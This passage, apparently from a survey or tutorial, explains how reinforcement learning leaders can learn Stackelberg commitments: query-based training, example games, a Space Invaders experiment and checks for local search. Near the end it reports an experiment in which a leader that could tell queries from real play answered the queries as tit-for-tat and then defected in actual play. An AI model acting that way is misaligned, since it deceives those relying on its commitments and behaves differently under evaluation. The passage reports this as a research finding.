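The commitment game shows how much the leader can lose this way. Suppose both players receive an entropy bonus with temperature 0.1, which makes their best replies unique and smooth. Up earns the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does, so the leader's best reply never changes, d_L is 0 and the assumptions hold. After one round, the leader plays Up almost all the time and the follower plays Left. The leader then earns about 2, but it could earn 3.27 by committing to p = 0.318.

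He et al. recommend regularisation to make the best replies change gradually, but this alone doesn't bring d_L d_F below 1. In matching pennies with an entropy bonus, each player's probability of heads changes up to 1/τ times as fast as the other's. When τ is below 1, alternating best replies move away from the equilibrium and end up in a cycle.

They extend the result to a large population of followers, again with a leader that optimises against fixed behaviour, and apply it to electricity tariffs. In a 100-day simulation, a utility learned to charge richer households higher fixed fees, and wholesale prices became less volatile. They don't compare the tariff with the best commitment, so the simulation doesn't show how much the utility could gain by anticipating its customers' responses.

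### Separating the leader's learning from the followers'

Gerstgrasser and Parkes keep the correct objective and turn the leader's task into a single-agent problem. This problem must include computing the followers' reply to each leader policy and evaluating the leader against it. An optimal leader policy is then, by definition, part of a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Their main theorem applies when the followers' algorithm learns about the leader only through queries about what the leader would do given some observation. In the first part of each training episode, the leader answers these queries and receives no reward. In the second, the followers' policies are fixed and everyone plays an ordinary episode. The leader must not be able to tell the two parts apart, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. Any reinforcement learning algorithm for such problems can train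 the leader, and the followers can use a different algorithm.

The theorem identifies the right problem, but a gradient method can still get stuck in it. Take the coordination game with a single query, and suppose the follower treats the answer as the leader's whole policy. If the leader plays A with probability p, its expected payoff is

2p² + (1 − p)².

A leader that starts below p = ⅓ still ends at B. Gradient domination fails because the leader must give the same answer in both parts of the episode. As in Bhandari and Russo's example with one shared parameter, the policy class doesn't include the policies that would do better by changing only a single step.

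The same setup has a different drawback in the commitment game, because one query reveals only one sampled action, not the probabilities behind it. The leader's expected payoff is then 3 − p, so it learns to always play Down and earns 3. This is more than the 2 it gets from gradient ascent on Φ, but finding the mixture worth 3.5 would take repeated queries.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes give the follower the leader's answers as an extra input, to avoid retraining the follower after every leader update. They first train this follower against randomly chosen leader policies, so that it learns to reply to any of them, and then freeze it and train the leader. They tested the method on 12 repeated games with two actions per player, ten rounds per episode and one round of memory.

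| Method | Steps of play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follower conditioned on the leader's policy | about 50,000, including the follower's training | at or near the optimum in all 12 games |
| Follower retrained by Q-learning | 500,000 or more where it converged | most of the harder games still well short at 2 million |
| Evolutionary search by Balaguer and colleagues | 1.28 billion | at or near the optimum |

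The last figure is the total length of training, and Balaguer and colleagues published no learning curves, so their method may have converged much earlier. The games are also small enough that a few queries fully describe the leader's policy.

A larger test used a two-player version of the Atari game Space Invaders. One player receives all the bullets and can sell them to the other, who earns ten times as much for each alien it hits. When the seller led, it learned to charge almost as much as a bullet was worth to the buyer. When the buyer led, it learned to accept only low prices. Both outcomes were optimal for the leader, given that prices came in steps of 0.25.

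### Followers that reply at once

Gerstgrasser and Parkes use a repeated prisoner's dilemma with modified payoffs to prove that the simpler approach of skipping the queries and letting the follower switch to its best reply before each episode can fail. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

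The leader does best with tit-for-tat, which makes the follower cooperate and earns the leader 0 per round. But the follower then never defects, so the leader never practises punishing defection. Under any other rule for responding to the follower's last move, the follower always defects. The leader then finds that cooperating after a defection earns −2 and punishing earns −3, so it learns not to punish. Neither tabular Q-learning nor a basic policy gradient can learn tit-for-tat.

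This is an extreme case of following the partial gradient. The leader's updates compare actions while the follower's behaviour stays the same, so they don't account for the value of punishment as a threat. Queries fix this because the leader answers the question about defections at the start of an episode, and the episode's total reward depends on that answer. Evolutionary search also succeeded in the experiments, since it compares whole policies by their total reward.

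The queries help only if the leader answers them truthfully. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave the leader a signal that distinguished queries from real play, it answered the queries like a tit-for-tat player and then defected throughout real play. The leader earned more than in equilibrium, but only by deceiving the follower about its commitment.

### Checks for a local search

In large games, local search is often the only feasible option, and a few checks that take little compute can reveal a bad result. The simplest is to restart from random policies. If a share q of starting points leads to the best commitment, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. In the coordination game with an exact follower, q is ⅔, so three runs all miss A less than 4% of the time.

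Restarts don't help when q is zero, as in the centipede game, where small steps lead to a payoff of 1 from every starting point. Two thirds of random starts in that game already earn more than 1, so the leader should record the best commitment it has evaluated, not just the last one. The record also keeps the best result from a run in the commitment game that steps past the jump at p = ½.

A second check is to retrain the followers. At the end of each experiment, Gerstgrasser and Parkes froze the leader and trained the follower for another 50 iterations. The follower didn't improve, except in runs designed to fail. This confirms that the follower was playing a best reply, but doesn't test the leader's choice. Testing that requires changing the leader's policy, retraining the followers and measuring the leader's payoff again. At p = 1 in the commitment game, switching to Down lowers the leader's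 payoff from 2 to 1 if the follower keeps playing Left, but raises it to 3 once the follower has retrained.

Some of the changes to the leader's commitment should be large, because no commitment between ½ and 1 improves on p = 1. The followers should also learn from scratch each time. In a game where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that a follower that kept its old policy could lock both players into its preferred outcome. This search can prove that a commitment isn't optimal, but not that it is, because it may miss a better one.

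The third check is to run the same algorithm on games small enough to solve exactly. Linear programs solve one-shot games with one follower. For Markov games, one can search a grid of leader policies, but only if the games are tiny. With ten states, two leader actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, the grid already has 26 billion policies.

When an exact solution is impractical, an upper bound may be enough. Suppose one controller chose both players' actions to maximise the leader's payoff, but had to give the follower at least what it could secure against a hostile leader. No commitment can earn the leader more than this controller would, because the follower's best reply always gives the follower at least the payoff it can secure. Computing the bound requires solving one zero-sum game and one linear program. In the commitment game, the follower can secure ½ and the bound is 3.5, so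 a leader earning 3.49 has almost nothing left to gain. In the centipede game, the bound is 3, slightly above the best commitment's 8/3, so a leader earning 1 has good reason to keep searching.
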